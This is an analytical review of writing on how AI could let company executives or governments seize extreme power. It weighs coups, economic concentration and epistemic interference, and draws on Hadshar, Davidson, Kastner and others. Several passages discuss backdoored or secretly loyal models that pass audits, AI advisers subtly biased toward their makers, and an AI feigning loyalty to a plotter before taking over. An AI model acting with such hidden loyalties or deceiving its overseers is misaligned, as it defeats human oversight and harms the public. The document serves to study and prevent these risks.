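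Current Affairs objects to the top of the list. The magazine argues that an autocratic government's repression of its own people doesn't make it a threat to anyone else, and that the danger to other countries depends on whether a government is aggressive. By that standard it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing the Vietnam War, the wars after the September 11 attacks and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. An abridged version of the review appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people interested in AI risk.

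The distinction is sound and weakens Amodei's case on the foreign route. He cites China's form of government and its AI capabilities as reasons to fear it, but says little about whether its leaders want to rule other countries. Mowshowitz makes a related point when he says the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others.

The objection matters less for the ranking as a whole, because states would stay above companies whether China or the United States came first. Repression at home is one of Amodei's three criteria, and he says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. Someone who cares as much about them as about people in other countries could accept everything Current Affairs says about aggression and still rank China first, though a reader concerned mainly with international domination might choose the United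 States.

Current Affairs also argues that Amodei's remedy could create the threat he fears. It cites the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. If the magazine is right, an American effort to stay far ahead in AI would make the foreign route more dangerous. Amodei would answer that falling behind is worse. The disagreement is largely about how China's leaders would behave, and analyzing AI can't settle that.

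### Earlier assessments

Amodei's focus on China follows an earlier shift in American policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the shift to 2021 and 2022, when a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a concern about China as an authoritarian state. The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports in October 2022.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, treat concentration of power as one form of malicious use, alongside dangers such as bioterrorism. They begin with governments. Officials who fear what ordinary people might do with AI could restrict it to a trusted minority and watch everyone else, which could end in a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Amodei similarly warns that an overreaction to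 AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss corporations after governments and treat them as a milder danger. They worry that companies will use AI to entrench their power at the public's expense, for example by manipulating customers. They don't develop a scenario in which an executive uses AI to overthrow a government, so company insiders appear mainly as people who run overly powerful businesses.

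Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives insiders a much more dramatic role in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), though China is still his main concern. He argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that Chinese spies could steal the key secrets from poorly protected American companies. He also thinks that if private companies built superintelligence, individual chief executives might well have the power to stage a coup against the US government. He compares this to giving one businessman command of the nuclear arsenal.

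Aschenbrenner's solution is a government-led project, because he trusts the American chain of command and constitutional checks more than a company's board. He sees the insider route as a serious danger that the state can remove by taking charge. Amodei is warier of the state, and lists democracies as the second-greatest threat. In Forethought's story, Dr Nathan Reeves seizes power from inside a national project, which is one way Aschenbrenner's solution could go wrong.

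80,000 Hours also has a profile by Stephen Clare on the risk of stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time. Such a regime would have to arise, dominate the world and then stay in power. AI could help at each stage, for example by making surveillance cheaper. The profile's historical examples are states, above all those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Company insiders are peripheral to the profile, which focuses mainly on how a regime spreads and lasts, and much less on who founds it.

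These works mostly rank states first, partly because of the questions they address. An author who starts from totalitarianism will naturally look at governments, since every totalitarian regime so far has been a government. Aschenbrenner instead asks who would control superintelligence when somebody first builds it, and in his account company executives become dangerous almost immediately.

### Amodei's essays on slowing down

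Amodei returned to AI risk twice in the autumn of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) opens with a list of risks that includes loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not the seizure of power by humans. He still worries about leaving AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, but he also proposes that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments on the pace of development, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

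In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. These principles concern how companies should build AI and do not change the January order of threats.

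The November essay does ask for more outside control over companies. Stanton (2026) reports it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* as a warning that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators mainly to check that companies keep their safety commitments, but they could also make it harder for an executive to misuse a company's AI in secret. Karpf doubts that such monitoring would achieve much without penalties, and points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish the banks.

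In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely responds to Amodei's statement that a constant theme of his essays is the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that the public wouldn't vote for it if asked. On this view, company leaders are already making decisions that belong to the public, without breaking any law or staging a coup. A ranking of threats by who might build an AI autocracy would leave out that kind of power.

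## 80,000 Hours and others: no single route first

Lovely argues that company leaders can take decisions away from the public without staging a coup. If so, there may be no plotter to look for. 80,000 Hours gave this possibility more attention during 2025. Fenwick's April profile was about people who seize power. Hadshar's December version also considers people who end up in control because they have become extremely rich or because nobody else can follow what is happening. Neither author says which kind of actor is the most dangerous.

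### From actors to dynamics

Fenwick's version for 80,000 Hours describes three pathways. In one, AI developers seize control. They might do this through systems that businesses, the army and the government all use but that are secretly loyal to the developers, or they might keep a very powerful system to themselves and use it to gather enough wealth and resources for a hostile takeover. Another pathway is a military coup by someone whom the army's AI obeys. The third is autocratisation by political leaders who use AI surveillance and law enforcement against the opposition.

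This list includes a method, the military coup, as well as actors. Fenwick mentions both military leaders and hostile foreign governments among those who might use it. Developers come first, and most of the suggested safeguards, such as monitoring how AI companies use their own models, apply mainly to them. But Fenwick never says that the order means anything.

The experimental evidence Fenwick cites is also about what developers could do. Researchers at Anthropic trained AI systems to behave normally until a secret trigger made them hostile, and this behaviour could survive standard safety training. The researchers weren't studying loyalty to a person, but Fenwick suggests that secret loyalties may be possible too. That is a reasonable inference about the technology, but it doesn't help predict whether an executive would want to try.

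Hadshar's version for 80,000 Hours replaces the pathways with three dynamics. In a power grab, people use AI to seize control of existing institutions. Economic forces could make some people so rich that they can influence or bypass those institutions. Epistemic interference erodes most people's ability to understand what is going on and to coordinate in their own interests. Company insiders could benefit from any of these, but so could others.

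| Dynamic | How AI company insiders could benefit | Who else could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Power grabs | They plant secret loyalties, hack military AI or overpower a state with far better AI | Heads of state, other officials, foreign adversaries |
| Economic forces | Their companies pay most of a government's taxes, or outgrow the rest of the economy | Countries that lead in AI |
| Epistemic interference | They build the AI advisers that everyone relies on and hide what their best systems can do | Governments that develop AI in secret or run persuasion campaigns |

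The experts Hadshar spoke to disagreed about which dynamic matters most, and she worries most about several of them combining. Someone who has seized a leading company or government can more easily get rich and control information. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a later power grab easier. People who don't understand what is happening can't organise to stop it.

In *New 80k problem profile*, her Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the December version, she wrote that some people who worry mainly about deliberate power-seeking mostly fear the head of an AI company, and others a head of state. She didn't take a side or say how many people hold each view.

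Hadshar explained the change between the versions in an interview with 80,000 Hours released in March 2026. She had first written a profile about AI-enabled coups, but dropped that framing partly because she had come to care more about the other dynamics, and also because it was "spicy" and might turn the subject into a partisan fight. A duller title seemed less likely to drive away people whose support she wanted. She did not give a lower likelihood of coups as a reason for the change.

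### Power grabs

Hadshar's account of automated military coups follows the Forethought report. She adds a second kind of power grab, "overwhelming cognitive advantage", in which someone has so much more skilled AI labour than everyone else that they could overpower a country directly. They could do this either by using superhuman strategy and persuasion to make others give way or by quickly building a secret army. She admits that this is even closer to science fiction than a coup by robots.

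In the interview, Hadshar said that a company could secretly build a robot army and take over the world only after a very large intelligence explosion, but that a head of state who wanted his army's AI to be personally loyal to him wouldn't need one. Even if several equally advanced companies were competing to supply his government, his plan would work if the country's institutions were already weakening and the companies failed to agree to refuse him. The state-led route therefore depends much less on one developer's capability lead than the most dramatic version of the insider route does.

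An executive with secretly loyal AI inside the government might never have to stage a visible coup. Hadshar suggested that the executive could have the systems follow some orders and ignore others. This, too, is most plausible if the executive's company is far ahead, since it would then be one of the few able to supply the government.

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that armies are slow to adopt new technology because they have long procurement processes and established suppliers who don't want competition. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only about four or five years, because the Americans thought they were racing the Nazis. She also worries about the slowness itself, because an army that has spent years avoiding AI won't have learned how to vet it and might then adopt a great deal at once.

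Hadshar and Davidson work together at Forethought but disagree about how central power grabs are. She says he takes economic and epistemic factors seriously but she gives them more weight, partly because she thinks a power grab might often come at the end of a long, messy process, when the world already looks very different. The group that seizes power might be some new organisation of humans and AI systems. Plans for protecting today's US government from a coup might be useless against it, so power grabs could be a poor place to intervene even if they are very important.

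### Economic forces

Hadshar extends Forethought's comparison between AI revenue and oil revenue. Democratic governments also look after their citizens because contented people work harder and are less likely to rebel, and automation could weaken both reasons. A government that relied on AI companies for revenue might end up serving them, and the companies' leaders would then have gained enormous influence without planning a takeover.

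By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the money as its own, and about 70% in the Gulf states. Norway remains a healthy democracy, but oil provides only about 30% of its revenue. One explanation is that Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, which would be good news for existing democracies. Another is that 30% is too small a share to damage a democracy. Hadshar expects that nearly all revenue will eventually come from AI in one way or another, so if the second explanation is right, Norway's example is little reason for optimism.

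Hadshar also considers the path that Forethought left off its list, in which one company or country outgrows everyone else. She thinks that company or country would need to start with more than half of world output. It would also have to give up some gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and accept the risk that a faction inside it might later try the same thing.

The United States is already about halfway to that starting point, while Walmart's revenue, the highest of any company, is about 0.6% of world output. A company of Walmart's size would have to grow its share roughly eightyfold to reach half. An AI monopoly might conceivably do this. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, close to half of all output, and Hadshar thinks a similar share might one day go to AI labour. But the company would have to collect nearly all of that money, and its government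 would have to allow it.

The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests quicker ways a leading company or country could make a temporary lead permanent, such as filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using its brief influence to shape regulation in its own favour. These are ordinary business tactics, and a company could begin them long before it had military power. In the extreme case, almost all power could end up with one country, one company or one person, but the paper doesn't rank the three.

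A commenter on Hadshar's announcement thought she had missed the most important economic argument, which comes from the writer Wei Dai. Companies stop growing partly because large numbers of people are hard to coordinate. Copies of a single AI system might not have that problem, so the most efficient company could be far bigger than any today. Hadshar doubted this, since an organisation made of identical minds might be less inventive, and one flaw could make all of it fail. She also argued in *New 80k problem profile* that economies of scale would produce extreme concentration only if one actor had much better AI, because many actors with similar systems could all gain the same efficiencies.

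### Epistemic interference

Epistemic interference can be deliberate or accidental. Executives and officials who want power have reasons to hide what their AI can do, and they could use it to lobby each member of Congress with tailored arguments and offers of superhuman help with re-election. Accidental interference could occur if events move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow, or if AI advisers favour the companies that built them because nobody thought carefully about how training would skew them.

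Company insiders have a particular advantage in slanting the advice that millions of people get from AI, because they build the systems that give it. A president who wanted to do the same would have to pressure a company or build a rival product.

Qureshi questioned whether AI would make much difference. She cited a study co-written by Hugo Mercier, who researches how people decide what to believe, which found that most people still get their news from established sources and are harder to mislead than many had feared. She also thought people would be suspicious of anything an AI system told them about its maker. Hadshar replied that so much would be happening that people would have to use AI to sort through it. Blatant bias might lead people to stop using it, which would protect them, so she worries more about bias too mild to put anyone off. She added that a few groups, such as journalists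 and the Supreme Court, may matter more than the general public, and asked where they will get their information in 10 or 20 years.

Evidence about how people read the news today can't settle what they will do when AI sorts it for them. Hadshar says this is the least studied of her three dynamics and probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration alone. But she thinks it may have an early point of no return. A public that can no longer make sense of events would probably also lose every later struggle over money or military power.

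### Apex AI

Hadshar's profile includes a fictional scenario that combines all three dynamics. In 2029, a US company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will use its industrial strength to overtake, so it merges all American AI development into Project Fortress, run by a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

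By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its rival Paradox AI a combined 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause an economic collapse and let China get ahead. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which run on Apex or Paradox models, and are told that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal "dies quietly".

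By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Apex and Paradox systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information the other members see. The executives could seize the council and dictate terms to other nations, but they don't need to, because they already get the decisions they want on every major issue.

In this insider route, the insiders never break with the state. Apex's executives hold a third of the seats on a government council and get what they want through the same systems the other members use, whereas Dr Nathan Reeves, in Forethought's story, has to surround the White House with robots. It would be hard to say in which year the executives took over, so a law or an alarm designed to detect a coup might never be triggered.

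The story also shows how Forethought's hope that a second developer would audit the first could fail. Paradox might have been able to find the bias in Apex's systems, but it has a reason not to look because it wants the merger.

Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, and several steps are convenient for Apex. The government lets a company with seats on the council supply the council's advisers. No other member insists on a second opinion from an independent system, even though Apex's rivals were only months behind in 2029. The courts, Congress and the press never interfere. A government that bought its advisers from several companies might prevent much of what follows.

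### Concentration without a coup

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how something similar could happen to a whole democracy. Elections continue, but parties use AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI is biased towards candidates who approve of those companies. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete by promising better handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people believe.

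Qureshi found it hard to imagine people giving up rights that their predecessors had spent decades winning. Retired and unemployed people can vote today even though the economy doesn't depend on their work, which suggests that democracies value political equality for its own sake. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States probably wouldn't take away the vote, but she worried that the vote would stop mattering. She added that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and that AI could change people's values quickly and in strange ways. An executive who took over the world might believe in democracy and give everyone the vote, but she would rather not rely on that.

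She also thinks people would lose their means of resisting. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes and unrest that would badly damage the economy, but strikes and unrest would do little harm once AI did all the work.

Hadshar pictures company leaders acting with others in these scenarios. The actors who gain the lead might be a mixture of AI companies, chip suppliers and the governments that host them. They would use their AI to turn the public against opponents and to make deals with anyone who might get in the way. The main winners could be an AI company's executives, government officials or a joint committee of both.

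### When nobody intends the outcome

Some researchers go further and argue that people could lose power even if nobody seeks it. In this scenario, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. A company might replace its staff with AI only to keep up with competitors, and a ministry might do the same to save money. Each decision could be sensible, but institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.

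In the usual account of gradual disempowerment, AI systems end up with power, whereas Hadshar writes about a few humans ending up with it. Researchers who work on gradual disempowerment have told her that this distinction is arbitrary. She more or less agrees, and says she makes it to keep the subject manageable. She thinks they differ mainly in emphasis, since they think more about impersonal forces and she also wants to consider ambitious people. When Qureshi asked which was more worrying, Hadshar leaned towards powerful people deliberately trying to get more power, and thought that was probably the world we would end up in.

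If gradual disempowerment is the main danger, asking whether executives or presidents are more likely to seize power is largely the wrong question. Executives might gain a great deal from gradual disempowerment for a while, but competition could also force them to hand their own decisions to AI. Some safeguards would also be less useful. For example, inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties could stop a coup, but it wouldn't help with a trend nobody had planned.

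*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. It argues that technology is always embedded in a society, and that ignoring this is an unrealistic simplification. The objection also applies to parts of Hadshar's economic argument. Voters, unions and courts would react to mass unemployment long before AI did all the work, and she accepts that governments would probably redistribute some of the gains.

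### Other maps of the problem

Stead and Hobbs divide extreme power concentration into three stages: a small group acquires power, disempowers most people and entrenches the result. These stages help in comparing routes because different actors start at different stages. The autocrats Amodei worries about mainly need AI for the third stage. An AI company's leaders are well placed for the first but far from the other two.

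Stead and Hobbs also draw attention to hardware. In early 2026 Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A chief executive whose company rents its computers from one of these firms could find that the firm, or its government, can switch them off, a possibility that most accounts of the insider route leave out.

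The sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between ideological, economic, military and political power offers another way to compare the routes. People can convert one kind into another, as when a billionaire funds a politician, but this is often difficult. A senior police official, for example, may never become rich or famous. Company leaders start with economic power and, through their AI advisers, growing ideological power, while heads of state start with political and military power. The insider route therefore depends on how easily AI would let executives convert their economic and ideological power into political and military power.

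Formation Research, a small organisation founded by Alfie Lamerton, comes closest to ranking the routes. Lamerton works on AI-enabled totalitarianism, coups and extreme power concentration, according to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton*. The organisation's overview, *Here Are The Pathways*, rates routes by how neglected they are among AI safety researchers. It rates AI takeover as the least neglected, conflict between great powers as somewhat neglected as an AI problem, and AI-enabled coups as highly neglected. It places the growing involvement of AI companies and their executives in politics among the most neglected. Its examples include a political fundraising group that Meta launched in 2025 to support technology-friendly candidates in state elections.

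This order doesn't show which route is most likely. Researchers might neglect a danger because it is new, or because they have looked at it and found it implausible. Formation Research also describes its own categories as somewhat arbitrary and expects the routes to combine. The order is still a useful corrective, because the literature covers secretly loyal robots much more than campaign donations.

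In 2026 Longview Philanthropy invited applications for grants that it expected to range from $100,000 to $2 million a year. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* lists twelve areas of work and states that they aren't in order of priority. The areas cover all three routes, and the section on secret loyalties names both an adversarial state and a small group inside an AI company.

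Two remarks in the document hint at an order. Longview calls the actions of frontier companies central to the problem, but it also thinks government use of AI will probably have the highest stakes. That resembles Amodei's view that states are the graver danger, though Longview doesn't claim that officials are more likely than executives to seize power. It plans to focus on democratic governments because it thinks authoritarian ones would be much harder to influence. A reader who judged the threats by its grants would therefore underestimate the threat from China.

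### Choosing without a ranking

The obvious objection to all these lists is that knowing several dangers exist doesn't help people much when they have to choose between them. A funder with money for one project might have to decide between better tests for secret loyalties, which mainly guard against company insiders, and stronger oversight of the government's own AI. Hadshar herself acknowledges the problem in *New 80k problem profile*, where she writes that people often work on measures that help with only one kind of threat, which is fine if the threats are about equally important but a mistake if one matters far more.

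Hadshar says nobody knows enough yet to rank the routes. Qureshi describes Hadshar's position as deliberately uncertain, because researchers have mapped the subject so poorly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wants to keep many possibilities in mind and avoid settling on one too soon. Longview also admits that it lacks detailed forecasts of how power might become concentrated.

In the meantime, Hadshar favours measures that would help whichever danger turns out to be greatest. If she had to pick one area, it would be epistemics, because people who understand what is happening can resist a coup, a monopoly or a slow loss of influence. Her examples include AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and public information about who is using which AI capabilities with how much computing power.

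This is a good answer for a funder who can choose such measures. It works less well for a government deciding how much authority it should have over AI companies, since weakening one may strengthen the other. Qureshi asked whom we should trust if we had to choose between letting companies do whatever they liked and giving the government extreme control. Hadshar said there was no robust answer. Some people would rather have Google as dictator of the world than the US government, because they think it would be more competent. Others would choose the government, because it represents people and faces stronger checks.

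## The case that an insider seizure is unlikely

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a seizure of power by a small group probably won't happen, though he considers the risk real. He finds several of the usual objections partly convincing, but many of them apply to a president as much as to a chief executive, so they give no reason to rank one above the other.

### Who would stop a seizure

Davidson's main reason for optimism is that power is widely distributed today and almost everyone gains by keeping it that way. Employees of an AI company don't want a few colleagues to take complete control of it. The rest of society, which holds most of the money and weapons, doesn't want one company to rule. People can also see the danger in advance and agree on safeguards, such as published rules for how AI systems should behave.

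Wiblin wondered whether blocking one group would just leave the opportunity for the next. He recalled Lenin's remark that the Bolsheviks found power lying in the street and only had to pick it up. Davidson replied that a good arrangement could sustain itself. If every powerful AI system refused to help with an illegal seizure, a plotter couldn't use those systems to build more obedient ones. Some people could safely have fully obedient AI if many had it and no one person controlled the most powerful systems. But a bad arrangement could sustain itself too, so a lot depends on what happens when superhuman AI first appears.

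This argument counts against every route, though not equally. Employees can restrain a chief executive only while he needs them, and AI may replace them early. But he would have few natural supporters outside the company, whereas a president starts with a party and millions of voters, some of whom may want him to have more power. So even an executive who corrupted his own company's AI fairly easily might find it very hard to get a country to accept him as its ruler.

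Regulators, voters and the press may also respond in time. Hadshar writes in her profile for 80,000 Hours that they will try very hard to protect their own power if they can tell what is happening, but she worries that epistemic interference will keep them from finding out. Davidson expects the warning signs to be ambiguous. Nobody will be sure whether anyone has planted a secret loyalty, and a politician who has gathered too much power may argue that democracy is too slow to keep up with authoritarian rivals. Even people who recognise the danger could lose the political fight over how to respond.

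Kastner is more hopeful about stopping executives. Kastner writes that a government that took the danger seriously should be able to prevent company insiders from making AI loyal to them, and that this should be considerably easier than preventing misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. The government would need to know early on what the companies were doing, and later it would need tamper-proof oversight of their staff. In Kastner's story, the oversight comes only after the chief executive has corrupted the models.

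If Kastner is right, an alert government makes a seizure by company insiders less likely but does little to prevent one led by the state. A government has authority over companies, but only courts, legislators and officials can restrain a head of state, and he would be trying to weaken them.

Wiblin suggested another defence: ordinary people and politicians will have their own AI advisers, perhaps one generation behind the best. Davidson thought a delay of six or twelve months could leave those advisers badly outclassed if progress were very fast. People would also have to use the advisers and believe them, and a legislator whose AI adviser warned him about secret loyalties might well ignore the warning.

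### Who would want to seize power

Wiblin also doubted that many leaders in countries like the United States and Britain would be willing to stage a coup. Neither country has had a serious attempt in a very long time, and people who have spent their careers in business or ordinary politics may find the idea unthinkable.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this argument has some force, but that people seldom dwell on a plan that can't work, especially when colleagues might notice what they are thinking. If AI made a coup feasible, more people would consider it. They might not have to do anything that felt violent, since the threat of an automated army could be enough.

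That is a reasonable account of why past restraint might not last, but it doesn't show that any particular executive would be tempted. OpenAI's founders did at least worry about one another. Kastner quotes an email from co-founder Ilya Sutskever, disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, which warns the recipient against a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". The email is evidence that people at the top of the industry took the possibility of a dictatorship seriously, though not that any of them wanted one.

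If ambition grows by small steps, as Davidson describes, controls on a leader's use of AI may be easier to introduce early. Wiblin objected that a leader planning a coup would never accept such controls, so only harmless companies would adopt them. Davidson replied that most future plotters wouldn't be planning anything yet. A chief executive with no thought of seizing power has little reason to resist a rule that applies to all staff, and by the time he is tempted, the rule may be a legal requirement.

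Whistleblowers are another obstacle, since most coups need several people and any of them might lose their nerve and report the plot. Davidson pointed out that plotters often reduce this risk by starting small and building trust. He cited Volkswagen, where a whole team cooperated on software that cheated emissions tests. Wiblin added that conspirators could agree to have a loyal AI system watch them all for signs of betrayal.

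An executive with obedient AI researchers might not need conspirators. Davidson regards this as new to AI. It makes whistleblowers a weaker protection against company insiders than against generals, who still have to recruit other officers until machines replace those officers. Even so, the chief executive in Kastner's story has to use a false pretext to get some of his access from a few submissive employees, and a less submissive employee might have asked questions.

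### How capable AI becomes

All of these scenarios assume that AI becomes far more capable. In a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepts that it may not, perhaps because there is a low limit on how well any system can persuade people or do AI research. If AI never became able to replace soldiers and officials, every route would look much less likely.

The ranking would change if AI did get that good but automated research sped up progress only a little. No developer could then gain and keep the large lead that the most dramatic insider scenarios require, whereas a president wouldn't need one. Such a small speedup is therefore one of the clearest reasons to rank heads of state above company leaders.

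Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and reject the idea of a sudden leap to superhuman AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

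They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, a plotter couldn't rely on an AI adviser to talk generals or legislators into surrendering.

Narayanan and Kapoor still take concentration of power seriously. They list it among the harms that normal AI could cause, along with democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. If their view of AI is right, they write, these harms matter far more than catastrophes such as an AI escaping human control, because they come from people using AI for their own ends. They think such harms are serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they are thinking more of the ordinary course of capitalism than of a coup. They want powerful AI to be widely available, partly because restricting it to a few developers would concentrate power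 further. Someone who agreed with them would worry less about a chief executive suddenly taking over a country, but could still worry a lot about what companies do with growing wealth and influence.

Their essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate and deeper analysis. Most of Forethought's paths to a coup depend on automated armies, so the essay casts doubt on the speed assumed in those paths but does not examine the paths themselves.

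A year later, the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with the two authors about jobs, since economic growth was still average and American unemployment was below 5%, but was much less reassured about dangerous uses of AI. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), explains that slow adoption is their argument about labour markets. It doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. For misuse, they rely on stronger defences.

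Insiders could be on either side of that distinction. An executive who used AI to break into government networks would be an attacker, and slow adoption wouldn't delay him. One who planned to command the army's robots through secret loyalties would have to wait until the army had robots, which could take many years.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Kapoor and Narayanan are also wary of governments. Strict control of AI would require officials to decide which models companies may release and what research they may publish, and the two expect demands for such powers to keep growing as AI improves. They warn against relying on emergency declarations and executive orders that bypass democratic checks. They don't compare the danger of company leaders with that of presidents, but their worry resembles Hadshar's concern about government oversight of companies.

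### What happened in 2026

*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that automation would gradually play a larger part in AI development, with no single moment when AI began to improve itself. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast much faster change, with AI agents expanding each leading company's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

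Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that the usual tests exaggerate how close full automation is, because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a study published in July, used a harder test. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have since released stronger models, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

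In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology view holds unless there is a sudden break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. He added that he wasn't very worried about this. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, since its effects might be gradual only at first.

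The events of 2026 have weakened the sceptical case mainly by making it easier to believe that an executive could control an extraordinary AI workforce. AI companies, where the insider route begins, already rely on their own systems for most of their code and a growing share of their research. There is much less new evidence that an executive could use such a workforce to take control of a country. The wider economy has changed much more slowly than the AI companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, and armies may be changing even more slowly.

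### A plotter who can't trust his AI

Suppose a chief executive orders his AI researchers to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him, and they report that they have done it. He can't confirm this by asking the model, because a model that has its own goals and is waiting for a better moment to pursue them would also claim to be loyal.

Kastner's story depends on two assumptions that make this problem hard to avoid. The first is that developers can solve alignment, meaning they can give AI systems the goals they intend. Otherwise the chief executive couldn't make the model loyal. The second is that nobody can confidently check a finished system's goals, or somebody would discover the plot. Kastner admits that these assumptions are in tension, because if people can't check a system's goals, it is hard to see how they could know they had given it the right ones. Kastner says many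 people at frontier AI companies seem to hold both views, while safety researchers tend to be more doubtful that alignment will be solved in time.

How serious the tension is depends on why the checks fail. The AI might recognise the tests or sabotage them, in which case the chief executive knows no more than the auditors do. But Kastner also allows that good tests may exist and that the company or government fails to run them. A chief executive who ran those tests privately and kept everyone else from running them would have much less to fear.

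Where the tests fail for everyone, Kastner thinks a plotter would have to be "unreasonably confident" to go ahead, and hopes this will deter some people. Hadshar also lists fear of misaligned AI among the reasons power might stay distributed.

The deterrent works only on people who think misalignment is likely. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he expects alignment to turn out fairly easy, with small setbacks along the way, and the deterrent would have little effect on an executive who agreed. A plotter could also find reassurance in Davidson's view that secret loyalties are technically more plausible than AI systems developing hidden aims by accident, because a developer can deliberately work to create and conceal a loyalty.

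The plotter might also be wrong to think the AI is loyal to him, and Davidson doesn't think his mistake would protect anyone else. Suppose the AI has its own goals and only pretends to be loyal. It helps him take power because he can hold office, found companies and buy military equipment, none of which an AI system could easily do in its own name. Once in charge, he follows its advice and puts it in control of more weapons, and eventually it gets rid of him. His coup would have succeeded for a time and opened the way to an AI takeover. Davidson compares this to the conquistadors, a few hundred men who helped local groups defeat one another until they were strong enough to rule by themselves.

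Kastner expects a takeover by a chief executive to be less likely if people recognise that alignment is too hard to solve without a government-led slowdown, because officials would then probably be watching what happened inside the companies.

Doubts about a model's loyalty could also deter presidents, but they should deter an executive more if he is acting in secret, because he can't ask independent experts to confirm that the model is loyal to him. A president who openly demands obedient robots can have the army test them and can compare several suppliers, although even those tests might not detect a system that behaves loyally until it has a chance to disobey.

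## Published probability estimates

Few of the writers who argue about these obstacles have estimated the probability that someone will overcome them. The published estimates are for different events, over different periods and under different conditions.

### The AI Futures Project's range

The figures that apply most directly to company leaders come from the AI Futures Project. Kastner reports that, assuming no AI takeover happens, the team members' guesses for the probability that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%. The range reflects disagreement within the team rather than a margin of error around a shared estimate. Kastner doesn't say where most of the guesses fell, and the guesses don't specify a date by which this would happen.

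The meaning of "dictator" here isn't quite clear. Just before giving the range, Kastner writes about a chief executive who effectively becomes dictator of the world. In the story that follows, the executive controls the United States and its share of space, while China keeps its own government and superintelligent AI. A team member who had the whole world in mind would presumably give a lower number than one thinking only of the United States.

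The story assumes that developers solve alignment in time, that a system's goals are harder to check than to instil, that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the head of that company is power-hungry. Kastner leaves readers to decide how doubtful the last assumption is.

By the end of Kastner's scenario, the chief executive controls so much that he sees no need for a coup. He is officially a special adviser to a president who has no real power, and Chinese diplomats settle matters with him before the two heads of state hold a ceremonial meeting. Kastner likens him to a shogun. The country is peaceful and prosperous, but Kastner warns that such a dictatorship could turn out much worse, with a harsher police state or even genocide.

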